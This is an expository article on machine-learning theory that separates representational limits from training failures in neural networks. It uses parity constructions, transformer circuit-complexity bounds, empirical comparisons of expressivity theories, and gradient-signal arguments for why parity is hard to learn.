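# Can the Network Not Represent the Algorithm, or Did Training Fail to Find It?

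## What it means for a solution to exist but not be found

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers rarely choose the weights themselves. They choose the form of the function, collect examples with correct answers, and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the examples. Researchers often want the network to carry out a particular procedure, such as long multiplication or a search through a graph, rather than just any procedure that gets the training answers right. The procedure they want is called the target algorithm.

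A network may fail to learn the target algorithm because no setting of its weights can carry it out, or because such a setting exists but training didn't find it. More data or a better training method can help only in the second case. A new architecture may be wasted effort in that case, since the old one was already sufficient.

### Weights, loss and circuits

We write f(x; w) for the output of a network on input x with weights w. In the simplest useful kind of network, the inputs feed a layer of hidden units, or neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values plus another bias. Larger networks stack many layers. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also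 contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

Training needs a number to minimise. The loss measures how far the network's answers lie from the correct ones, for instance as the average squared error over the training examples. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, and the loss plus any penalty is the objective. Gradient descent lowers the objective in small steps. At the current weights it computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the objective would change with each weight, and then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

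new w = w − η ∇L(w)

Here L is the objective, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. The rule uses only the slope at the current point, so the weights stop moving where the slope is zero, even if a much better setting exists elsewhere.

The finished weights aren't labeled with what they do, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, look for circuits in them. A circuit is a set of weights, neurons or attention heads that together carry out an identifiable computation.

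### A network for the parity of three bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. For three bits with sum s, this formula gives the parity:

s − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

There are only four values of s to check.

| s | ReLU(s − 1) | ReLU(s − 2) | Formula | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
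| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | 1 |

The formula is already a network with three hidden units. Their input weights are all 1, and their biases are 0, −1 and −2. The output weights are 1, −2 and 2, and the output bias is 0. (The unit with bias 0 computes ReLU(s), which equals s because s is never negative.) A construction is an explicit setting of the weights like this one, written by hand or by a compiler. This one proves that a network with three hidden units can compute three-bit parity, even if every training run fails to find such weights.

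The proof covers only three bits. With four bits on, the formula gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2 instead of 0, and adding the term −2 ReLU(s − 3) corrects it. Each extra bit requires one more unit, which is consistent with the remark in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) that standard networks can compute parity at a size that grows linearly with the input.

A network can also compute three-bit parity without counting. It can use four hidden units, each detecting one of the inputs with an odd number of 1s: ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 on the input 100 and 0 on the other seven, two similar units detect 010 and 001, and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) detects 111. Their sum is the parity. This network is a lookup table, but its outputs match the counting network's on all eight inputs. For n bits, the counting network needs n hidden units, while the lookup table needs 2ⁿ⁻¹. So if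 counting is the target algorithm, correct answers on three bits do not show that a network has learned it.

### Representable and reachable

Let g be the function that researchers want, and let S be the set of all weights w for which f(x; w) = g(x) on every input x under consideration. If S is empty, the architecture has a representational limit; otherwise, g is representable. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) calls this property expressibility and defines it formally as the existence of a function in the class that agrees with the target on every input, whether or not anyone could discover that function from data. The paper adds that this definition is meaningful only if the class is restricted, because the class of all functions contains every target. A claim about representability therefore has to state the architecture, the input length and the numerical precision. If the target is a particular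 algorithm and not just a function, S includes only the weights that carry out that procedure.

For a fixed training procedure, including its data, loss, starting weights and number of steps, let R be the part of S where training ends up with reasonable probability. The target is reachable if R is not empty. If R is empty but S is not, the result is a search failure, meaning that a solution exists but training does not find it.

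Theorists tend to say explicitly that proving a suitable network exists does not show that training will find it. Lecture slides from the University of Washington note that the classical approximation theorems all prove only existence, and leave how to find the network to the next topic. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks with certain geometric abilities exist, but warns that gradient descent may not consistently reach them. Another way to study the gap is to train a "student" network to match a target function g defined by a "teacher" network, as in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026). A student with at least as many neurons as the teacher can represent g, so the remaining question is whether it can learn g. The paper treats learnability as depending on the teacher, the starting weights,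 the data, the student's spare neurons and the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights).

S usually contains many weight settings, and a construction gives only one of them, so a trained network's distance from the construction is poor evidence that training failed. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) gives explicit weights for a class of logical rules, then reports that gradient descent settles far from those weights and that the trained network can still score well on inputs unlike its training data.

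### Training as program search

The question came up in a debate about whether training is a search through a space of programs. In May 2017 François Chollet, creator of the Keras software library, took the pessimistic side in a Keras Blog post, *The limitations of deep learning*. He argued that for most programs, either no network of practical size exists, or one exists but may not be learnable because the transformation is too complex or the data are missing. His main example was that no amount of data would let a network read a product description and produce the code. Language models now do this routinely, so he was wrong, at least for this task, to put most of the blame on what networks can represent.

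Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0*, from the same year, is more optimistic but uses the same two ideas. The engineer's choice of architecture defines a subset of program space, and gradient descent searches that subset for a program that works. In *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a talk at MIT, Ilya Sutskever said that finding the shortest program that explains some data is computationally intractable, but that gradient methods find a small circuit (by which he meant the whole network, not a part of one) surprisingly often. He conceded that "you can't solve it always, but you can solve it sometimes", and that it is easy to design data sets on which the search fails, though he saw little sign of the problem in practice.

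In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) disagree with Sutskever about what happens in practice. They describe "expressivity-trainability gaps" and hold that ordinary training fails to find known solutions even for fairly simple problems. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Sutskever wanted a network that does well on its data by any method, while Saldyt and Kambhampati want it to learn a particular algorithm, which is a much narrower goal.

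They also had a tool that the earlier debate mostly lacked, a compiler that translates a program into weights that compute it exactly. Karpathy remarked in 2017 that writing code directly in weights is hard, and that he had tried. Saldyt and Kambhampati trace the compiler technique back to the early 1990s. Karpathy still describes training as a search of program space, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, but he now says that verifiability best predicts success. A task is verifiable if a machine can make many attempts at it and score them. This depends on the objective and the data, and has little to do with what the architecture can represent.

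### Five causes of failure

"Training did not find it" covers several situations. Jeremy Bernstein, lecturing on deep learning at MIT, divides the subject by asking whether a network that fits the data exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether it does well on unseen data. A finer division into five causes is more useful for diagnosing a failure, and the parity network can illustrate four of them.

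- **No weights compute the target.** Remove the hidden layer, and the network becomes c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. To be right when at most one bit is on, it needs c = 0 and every weight equal to 1, and it then gives 2 for two bits, where the parity is 0.
- **The data fit several algorithms equally well.** Leave the input 111 out of training, and a network that tests whether exactly one bit is on gets the other seven inputs right. Changing the last output weight of the counting network from 2 to 1 produces it.
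- **The objective favours another solution,** in the sense that its value is lower there. Give the network four hidden units and penalise the sum of all squared weights and biases. The counting network has a sum of 23 and the four detectors have 20, with zero loss in both cases.
- **The optimiser does not arrive at a solution that the objective favours.** Start with every input weight at 1 and every hidden bias at −4. All hidden units then output zero with zero slope on all eight inputs, and gradient descent can move only the output bias, which settles at ½.
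- **No known efficient method could find the solution from the data.** A network can hold the secret key of a modern cipher in its weights, but nobody knows a practical way to recover that key from examples of messages and their encryptions.

Adding 111 to the training set removes the ambiguity in the data, but the penalty is still lower for the detectors when all eight inputs are present. (Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Rescaling this way to minimise each sum widens the gap, to about 22 against 16.) When the data do leave a tie, something else breaks it, perhaps the penalty or the starting weights.

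The last two causes are also easy to confuse. Suppose the target is the parity of some unknown subset of n bits. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* proves that gradient descent on the full data set needs more than polynomially many steps in the worst case. Yet solving linear equations modulo 2 recovers the subset quickly from clean examples, so the optimiser is at fault. If random errors corrupt the answers, this method fails and no efficient alternative is known.

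### What a failed run leaves open

A training run produces a set of weights and a measure of how well the network performs with them. Any of the five causes could explain bad performance. The pattern of errors narrows them down a little. If the network cannot fit even its training examples, ambiguous data is not the cause, but the other four remain possible.

Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, show that a failure of training can look the same as an inability to represent the target. They used a network whose limits they could work out exactly. Each hidden unit raises its value to a fixed power k, and the output is always a combination of the same k + 1 functions, however many hidden units there are. The tasks were arithmetic modulo 97 on two numbers a and b. A target of the form ma + nb, with m and n small whole numbers, is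 representable if and only if m + n = k, which can be checked without training. All 510 runs on unrepresentable targets failed to fit even the training examples, while 74 of the 75 runs on representable targets succeeded. The remaining run, on a + 5b with k = 6, was put in the same "fail" category as the 510 impossible ones. The team knew from the algebra that a solution existed, so they reran the task with more steps and a cap on the size of the gradient, and training solved it.

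The limit also depended on how the numbers entered the network. When Kam and colleagues let the network learn its own encoding of a and b, training solved 38 of the 39 tasks at every k they tried, all except the product ab. An ordinary ReLU network fitted the training data on all 39 tasks. On the hardest ones, it reached 99% accuracy on unseen inputs 3,700 to 7,500 steps later than on the training data, so someone who stopped early would have recorded a failure.

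For most networks nobody has such an exact test, and repeated training is a weak substitute. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained graph networks at least 128 times on depth-first search, which explores a graph by following one path to its end before backing up. The networks scored about 99% on graphs of the sizes they had trained on but averaged 12% on larger ones, where the best run reached 21%. This is good evidence that the training procedure does not find a general solution, but it does not show that one exists for these networks. The paper's compiled programs don't show this either, because they implement two other algorithms, breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford.

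Success is more informative than failure, because one network shown to carry out the target algorithm proves that the algorithm can be represented, and repeated success shows that training can find it. After a failure, the most useful evidence is a construction, which rules out a representational limit and lets us compare the objective at the constructed weights with its value where training stopped. If the objective is lower at the constructed weights, training failed to minimise it. This happened in the run stuck at ½, which had a loss of ¼, compared with zero for the counting network. If the objective is higher at the constructed weights, as with the penalised counting network, a perfect optimiser would have moved away from them.

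### Searching weights and searching parts

Training searches over weights. Circuit extraction is a different search that starts after training and leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher looks for a mask, a choice of which parts of the network to keep and which to switch off, such that the remaining parts still carry out the computation of interest.

The number of possible masks is finite but large. If three of a network's 100 hidden units compute parity, there are 161,700 possible groups of three, and about 10³⁰ possible masks if nobody knows how many units to keep. Practical methods cannot try all 10³⁰, so they rank parts by a score that is faster to compute, or use gradient descent again, this time to adjust the mask, and either approach can miss a circuit that exists.

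When a search for a circuit finds nothing, the result is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as a failed training run. Training may never have formed the circuit. The network may get the right answers in another way, as the four-detector network does, so a researcher who looks for counting units in it will correctly find none. Or the method may have missed a circuit that is present. Researchers can check for this kind of failure only where they already know the answer, for example by building a known circuit into a network and searching for it.

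## What transformers can and cannot represent

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in its input and updates the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads carry information between positions, and a small ReLU network then transforms each position's vector on its own. For position i, an attention head computes a score sᵢⱼ for every position j that it may read from, and turns the scores into weights:

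αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

In soft attention, which practical models use, a head outputs a weighted average of the values it reads, with positive weights that add up to 1. The weights come from scores that depend on the contents of both the position doing the reading and the position being read, so a head can give more weight to positions that contain a particular symbol. If all the scores are equal, the head computes a plain average. Theorists also study hard attention, where a head reads only the position with the highest score.

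A transformer has the same number of layers regardless of input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) therefore treats fixed-depth circuits as the natural comparison, and much of the theory of what transformers can represent depends on this comparison.

### Two kinds of proof, and a dispute about parity

A construction, like the three-bit parity network, proves that a network can represent an algorithm. Proving that an algorithm is not representable requires an upper bound, which is a theorem that everything a given kind of transformer can compute belongs to some limited class. No setting of the weights can compute a target outside the class, but a target inside it may still be out of reach, because the class may be larger than what transformers can compute. The lack of a known construction doesn't settle the question either, since there may be one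 that nobody has found yet, as was the case with parity for several years.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that no transformer with hard attention computes parity at every input length. The proof fixes a small fraction of the input bits so that each first-layer head attends to one of a few positions, whatever the other bits are. Each first-layer output then depends on only a few input bits, so the proof can treat these outputs as the input to the next layer and repeat the argument. After the last layer, the network's output depends on at most c of the unfixed bits, where c does not grow with input length. A long enough input therefore has an unfixed bit that does not affect the output, even though flipping it changes the parity.

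Hahn's result for soft attention is weaker. Changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by n, so the network's probabilities for "odd" and "even" approach chance as strings get longer. This limits the network's confidence but does not necessarily limit its accuracy, because a probability of 0.500001 for the right answer still counts as correct. Hahn's abstract states more broadly that self-attention "cannot model periodic finite-state languages", which include parity. For soft attention, this is true only if modelling a language requires confident predictions.

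*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) settled the question of accuracy with a two-layer, two-head construction. Let k be the number of 1s and n the number of positions, including a marker at position 0.

1. A first-layer head gives every position equal weight, which yields the average k/n.
2. The ReLU network at each position i compares k/n with i/n, which the position encoding supplies. It outputs 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise.
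3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even ones. The difference between them is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

When n is even, the magnitude of this difference is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a positive constant in the weights. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, an odd string gets a probability of about 0.5000004. The network made no errors at lengths up to 1,000, but its confidence was almost zero, as Hahn's result requires.

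Hahn's limit on confidence depends on how layer normalisation is implemented. In most transformers, this operation rescales vectors to a standard size after each step. Chiang and Cholak used it to amplify the tiny difference until the loss was as low as they liked at any length. This works only if the software divides by the exact spread of the vector. Real implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and then Hahn's limit applies again.

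Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encoding as their construction, then tried many other settings, but none learned parity. As a possible explanation, they showed that the loss rises and falls rapidly as the single weight that sets the scale of k/n varies. An error of 0.2% in that weight turns a count of 500 into 501, which reverses the answer. This is only a partial explanation, because it describes the loss around one construction and others exist. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025), for example, gives one with three layers.

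### Circuits and counting programs

Most of the upper bounds use two classes of circuit. The first, AC⁰, contains the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, where a gate may take any number of inputs and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. For example, a single AND gate can test whether all bits are 1. AC⁰ was shown in the 1980s to contain neither parity nor majority, the problem of deciding whether at least half the bits are 1.

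TC⁰ extends AC⁰ with gates that compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. One such gate computes majority, and two layers of them compute parity. For each j from 1 to n, a gate in the first layer tests whether at least j bits are on, and a final gate adds the results for odd j and subtracts those for even j. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) summarises results showing that hard-attention transformers lie within AC⁰, so they can compute neither majority nor parity. Soft-attention transformers lie within TC⁰, and that bound rules out neither function.

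To prove in this way that soft attention cannot perform a task, someone has to show that the task lies outside TC⁰, and few such proofs exist. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes super-polynomial lower bounds for general TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem. Theorists therefore rely on conjectures, such as the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input grows.

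*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories, including C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs compile into soft-attention transformers. Each program therefore shows that a transformer can compute a particular function. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with logic. A program can compute majority by counting the 1s and the 0s and comparing the two counts. Parity has no C-RASP program, because these operations cannot test whether a count is even. Transformers can still compute parity, as Chiang and Cholak's network does with help from its position encoding.

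### What the verdict depends on

Replacing hard attention with soft attention makes majority representable, but only with enough numerical precision. The TC⁰ bound assumes that the number of bits per number grows with the logarithm of the input length. Altabaa and colleagues report that if the precision stays fixed and the network rounds after every operation, soft-attention transformers are again limited to AC⁰ and cannot represent majority. If the network rounds everything except the sums inside attention, C-RASP programs still compile, including the one for majority. A theorem about "fixed-precision transformers" can therefore imply that majority is representable or that it isn't, depending on where the rounding happens.

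If a transformer's width, the length of its vectors, can grow with the input, one position can collect the whole input and its ReLU network can do the rest of the computation. We therefore learn little about the architecture from such a construction. When width is limited, the type of attention matters greatly. Altabaa and colleagues prove that one soft-attention head can look up an item among 2ᵐ stored items using vectors of length m + 2, while a C-RASP program needs a size of order 2ᵐ/m. For a million items, the head needs a width of 22, while the program needs a size in the tens of thousands, up to a constant factor.

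Depth limits how many steps the network can chain, which matters for problems such as graph connectivity. The TC⁰ bound no longer applies if the number of layers grows with the input or if the model writes out intermediate steps. Yuan and colleagues also list multi-digit addition among the computations that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot perform. The circuit bounds cannot support that claim, because addition is in AC⁰.

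All these results concern a single network that must work at every input length. The problem is much easier at one fixed length, as the two three-bit parity networks showed. Hahn's theorem does not rule out a hard-attention transformer that computes the parity of eight bits. Real models have a maximum input length, so an impossibility proof matters in practice only if the limit takes effect below that maximum.

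Even a trivial task can be hard for a transformer to do at every length. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report the first bit of a string. Those trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than chance on strings of length 1,000, because attention to the first position became diluted. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the string's length, fixed this.

### Seven theories against trained networks

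Altabaa and colleagues tested how well theories of this kind predict what training achieves. They used each of seven theories to predict whether each of 19 tasks would be "easy" or "hard", wherever the theory applied, and proved new results where the literature had none. They applied each theory's own criterion, even where no theorem connects it with real transformers.

In the main experiment, the team trained transformers from scratch, each with 4 layers, 4 heads and vectors of length 256. They used six input sizes from 8 to 256 and five training sets from 256 to 65,536 examples, and ran each combination with five random seeds for 2,048 steps per run. For most tasks, they rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100%. They counted a task as easy if at least one seed reached 90% at input size 256 with any of the training sets.

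A second experiment tested length generalisation, meaning correct answers on inputs longer than any in training. It trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. It covered 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, again with five seeds each, and one successful network was enough for a positive result. A third experiment tested five pretrained language models on the tasks, with reasoning switched off, at sizes up to 128.

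The table gives each theory's verdict on majority and parity, and how many of its predictions matched each experiment.

| Theory | What it models | Majority | Parity | Main experiment | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Hard attention to earlier positions | Hard | Hard | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | AND, OR and NOT circuits | Hard | Hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
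| TC⁰ | Circuits with threshold gates | Easy | Easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Counting programs | Easy | Hard | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Machines that exchange messages, with unlimited local computation | Easy | Easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | How much information must pass from earlier to later text | Hard | Easy | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | How often flipping one bit flips the answer | Easy | Hard | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

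C-RASP and star-free did best in the main experiment, but TC⁰ and MPC did worse than a rule that calls every task hard, which would have been right on 11 of the 19 tasks. On longer inputs, the same rule would have been right on 10 of 16, and only C-RASP did better among the theories that cover all 16 tasks. On the language models, the rule would have been right on 15 of 17, more than any of the theories.

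The language-model results are also weak evidence about what transformers can represent. Without reasoning, the models, including GPT-5, failed on majority, which the 4-layer network learned from scratch. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, but reasoning involves writing intermediate steps, which none of the seven theories covers.

### Why "hard" predictions held up better

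In the main experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions came true, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. Part of the gap arises because more tasks were hard than easy. Two of the hard tasks involve deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. All six theories that apply to these tasks predicted they would be hard, which accounts for 12 of the 34 successes. Without these two tasks, 22 of the remaining 28 "hard" predictions came true.

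A valid proof that no weights solve a task at every length also covers the weights that training finds, so training must fail once the inputs are long enough. A prediction that a task is "easy" doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. At best, it rests on a construction of weights that solve the task, which training may not find. When the prediction is based on the TC⁰ upper bound, it means only that the bound does not rule out the task.

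Most of the six wrong "hard" predictions came from theories that leave out an operation that real attention can perform. The hard-attention theories lack averaging, so they wrongly predicted that majority would be hard. C-RASP lacks lookup by content, so it wrongly predicted that two tasks would be hard: reading the symbol at a requested position, and one-step induction, a lookup task described below.

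A correct prediction that a task is hard can still have the wrong explanation, and parity is the best example. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a training set of 65,536 examples contains each of them about 256 times. Yet accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% across the five seeds. The predictions of failure based on star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP all relied on limits that apply only when one network must handle every length.

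A solution exists at length eight. One head can average the bits, and the ReLU network can turn the count into the parity, much as the three-bit network does. These models use a smoothed version of ReLU, which makes no difference here. Each string in the data has only one possible answer, and the objective had no penalty on large weights, so the constructed network would have had a much lower loss than the trained ones. The optimiser did not find such a solution within 2,048 steps. Altabaa and colleagues also read the result as a failure of optimisation, and suspect that the sensitivity theory comes closest to the real mechanism.

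Another case is one-step induction, in which the network finds the most recent earlier occurrence of a string's last symbol and outputs the symbol after it. In the string c d b a c b a, the earlier a is in fourth place, so the answer is c. Two-step induction repeats the procedure from that c. The earlier c is in first place, so the answer is d.

The 4-layer network learned one-step induction at every size, and 5 of the 27 set-ups in the second experiment extended it to size 256. The network solved the two-step version only at size 8 and never solved the three-step version. Depth does not seem to be the obstacle, since a known construction of constant width needs three layers for either two or three steps. That construction may use a different position encoding from the trained network, so a failure of learning is likely but not proven. All three versions count as hard under C-RASP because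 it cannot look things up by content. The one-step result shows that trained transformers can, so this limit does not explain their failure on two steps.

Altabaa and colleagues also found a case where changing the training signal helped. When trained only on the final answer, the network failed to learn whether a graph contains a given edge. They then added a training label for each edge in the list, marking whether it was the one in question, and moved the question to the front. The network now solved every size except 128, where the best seed reached 87%. Because they made both changes at once, the labels may not account for all of the improvement, but the 4-layer network can clearly represent the lookup when the question comes first.

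Training did find a solution to bracket matching, but very rarely. The network reads a balanced string of brackets and lists, after each one, which symbols could legally come next. It solved every size when the nesting was at most four deep, but only 64 pairs when depth was unlimited, with either one or two types of bracket. For one type, counting is enough, because a closing bracket is legal if there have been more opening than closing brackets, and the string may end if the numbers are equal. C-RASP can express this, so a transformer construction exists.

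In the second experiment, a network with no position encoding beyond a start marker trained on at most 32 pairs of one type of bracket and then handled 256 pairs. This happened in one of 135 runs (27 set-ups with five seeds each). No run succeeded with two types of bracket, but that failure is harder to interpret because the task requires tracking the order of the open brackets as well as their number. C-RASP has no program for this, and none of the other theories in the comparison provides a fixed-width transformer that does it.

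## Why gradients can carry too little information to find a solution

Gradient descent gets information about its target only through the gradient. If the gradient at the current weights is almost the same whichever target produced the training data, the next step is almost the same too, so training has almost nothing to guide it towards the right target. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved that this happens when the target is one of many functions that are uncorrelated with each other. Their main example is the parity of an unknown subset of d bits.

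### The gradient barely depends on the target

Write a bit as −1 if it is on and +1 if it is off. The parity of a subset is then the product of its bits, which is +1 when an even number of them are on and −1 otherwise. Each bit may belong to the subset or not, so there are 2ᵈ possible targets. Let h be the target that produced the answers, and let E denote an average over all inputs. If the loss is ½E[(f − h)²], its rate of change with a single weight wⱼ is

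∂L/∂wⱼ = E[f gⱼ] − E[h gⱼ]

where gⱼ is the rate at which the network's output changes with wⱼ. The target appears only in the last term, the correlation between h and gⱼ.

The parities of two different subsets are uncorrelated. Their product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the subsets, and this is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions in space, and gⱼ behaves like an arrow with squared length E[gⱼ²]. The squares of an arrow's components along perpendicular directions add up to no more than its squared length:

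Σₕ E[h gⱼ]² ≤ E[gⱼ²]

All 2ᵈ targets therefore share a fixed total, and their average share is at most E[gⱼ²]/2ᵈ. Adding up over the weights gives the theorem:

variance of the gradient over targets ≤ G²/2ᵈ

Here G² is the sum of E[gⱼ²] over all the weights. The architecture matters only through G, so extra layers or units do not help unless they make G exponentially large. The same argument works for any family of uncorrelated targets, with the size of the family in place of 2ᵈ.

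### Thirty bits

For d = 30 there are 2³⁰ targets, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/√(2³⁰), or G/32,768. Training usually estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, which adds random error. While the network's predictions are no better than chance, the error from m examples is about G/√m. A batch of 1,000 gives an error of about G/32, roughly a thousand times that limit. Reducing the error to G/32,768 takes about a billion examples, as many as there are 30-bit strings.

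Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one layer of 10d ReLU units on this task, so the network for 30 bits had 300 units. They also showed by construction that fewer than 50 units can represent any parity of 30 bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 it stayed at chance for as long as they trained.

Averaging over every possible input would remove the sampling error. This is feasible for 30 bits, but with more bits, rounding errors can still hide the signal. Suppose each computed gradient may be off by up to G/10⁷, roughly the precision of 32-bit numbers. For d = 100, the bound implies that at any given weights, fewer than one target in 10¹⁶ has a gradient that differs from the average by more than this. For all the others, the computer could return the average gradient, so training would take the same step whichever of them was the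 target. After a billion steps, fewer than one target in ten million would have affected the path of training.

This argument assumes the errors are chosen to be as unhelpful as possible. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) points out that an earlier impossibility theorem of this type holds only for certain adversarial errors. Ordinary rounding errors are not chosen to hide the target, so the theorem is strong evidence about real training but not quite a proof.

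### Averages and individual examples

The training examples themselves contain plenty of information about the subset. Go back to writing bits as 0 and 1, and let vᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the subset. Each example is then a linear equation modulo 2. Suppose the answers for 110, 011 and 111 are 1, 1 and 0:

v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1, v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the last gives v₃ = 1, so v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1, and the subset is {1, 3}. This method, Gaussian elimination, needs about d independent examples and about d³ steps. For 30 bits, 40 random examples almost always contain 30 independent ones, and solving them takes tens of thousands of operations.

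Gaussian elimination combines individual examples, whereas a gradient over a large data set contains only averages. Learning theorists model this restriction with statistical queries. Each query gives the average of a chosen quantity, such as how often the answer agrees with the first bit, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Because an answer y is either +1 or −1, any such quantity has the form a(x) + y b(x), and its average depends on the target parity h only through the correlation between h and b. If the quantity stays between −1 and 1, the squares of these correlations add up to at most 1 over all parities, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ.

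With τ = 0.001, one query can single out at most a million parities. For 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ parities, so covering them takes about 10²⁴ queries. Gradients are lists of such averages, one for each weight, so the limit applies however an optimiser uses them.

Random errors in the answers reverse the comparison between the two methods. If 10% of the answers are wrong, every correlation with the target shrinks to 80% of its size, which hardly affects an algorithm that uses averages. But a single wrong equation usually makes elimination produce the wrong subset. Trying again with other examples soon works for 30 equations, which have about a 4% chance of all being correct, but is impractical for 1,000, where the chance is about 10⁻⁴⁶.

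Enough noisy examples still determine the subset, because the right parity agrees with about 90% of the answers and every other parity with about half. But checking all 2ᵈ candidates takes exponential time, and nobody knows an efficient method. In the noisy case, replacing gradient descent would not obviously help, because the difficulty appears to lie in the problem rather than in gradient descent.

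### What "gradient descent cannot" leaves out

The limit on averages does not strictly cover stochastic gradient descent, because it updates the weights after only one or a few examples. In 2020, Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that this matters in principle by designing a network, with special starting weights, in which stochastic gradient descent emulates any efficient learning algorithm. Kim and Suzuki cite this result as showing that networks trained this way can learn parities in polynomial time.

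"Gradient descent cannot learn parity" is therefore false as a general statement. It holds, with the caveat about adversarial errors, when training uses averaged gradients of limited accuracy and the subset is drawn at random after the network and its starting weights are fixed. Abbe and Sandon's network can learn parity because its designers build the learning algorithm into it, and the gradient steps mainly supply data. Nobody would expect an ordinary network with random starting weights to contain Gaussian elimination by chance. The result still shows that a claim about reachability must also specify batch size and gradient precision.

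The argument also depends on the subset being drawn at random, because a designer who knew the subset in advance could start from the solution. The variance bound doesn't cover a single fixed target, such as the parity of all the bits, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable recurrent network can learn that parity.

### Small subsets

The bound limits the average share of the gradient's signal, and some parities get far more than the average. If the subset is known to contain exactly three of 30 bits, there are only 4,060 candidates, and the bound rises to G²/4,060. Small subsets also tend to get a larger share in an ordinary network.

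A single ReLU unit with 31 input bits, all weights equal to 1, and no bias shows why. With bits written as ±1 again, the part of the gradient on weight i that depends on the target is proportional to the average of h(x)xᵢ over all inputs x, counting the product as zero when the unit is off. If bit i is in the subset, h(x)xᵢ is a parity of one bit fewer. Otherwise it is a parity of one bit more, which correlates less with whether the unit is on. The table gives the size of this average for several subset sizes.

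| Bits in the subset | Weight on a relevant bit | Weight on another bit | Examples needed for the relevant signal to equal the sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | about 100 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | about 80,000 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 0.00006 | about 6.5 million |

Relevant weights get a larger push than the others at every subset size in the table, but the push shrinks quickly as the subset grows. The rest of the gradient is the same for all 31 weights at this starting point, so the difference can accumulate over many steps.

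*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that a variety of networks learn parities of k bits out of n. On small problems this took roughly n^O(k) steps, meaning n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the lower limit for statistical query algorithms. The error stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. During the flat period, the gradient steadily amplified the relevant weights through a gap like the one in the table, although neither the loss nor the error rate showed any progress. The paper's analysis rules out blind search, which would look similar from the outside and take a similar number of steps.

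In practice, success can be unreliable. Altabaa and colleagues also trained their 4-layer transformer on parities of a few hidden bits. At each size from 64 bits upwards, at most one of the 25 runs succeeded, though one did succeed at 256 bits.

### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

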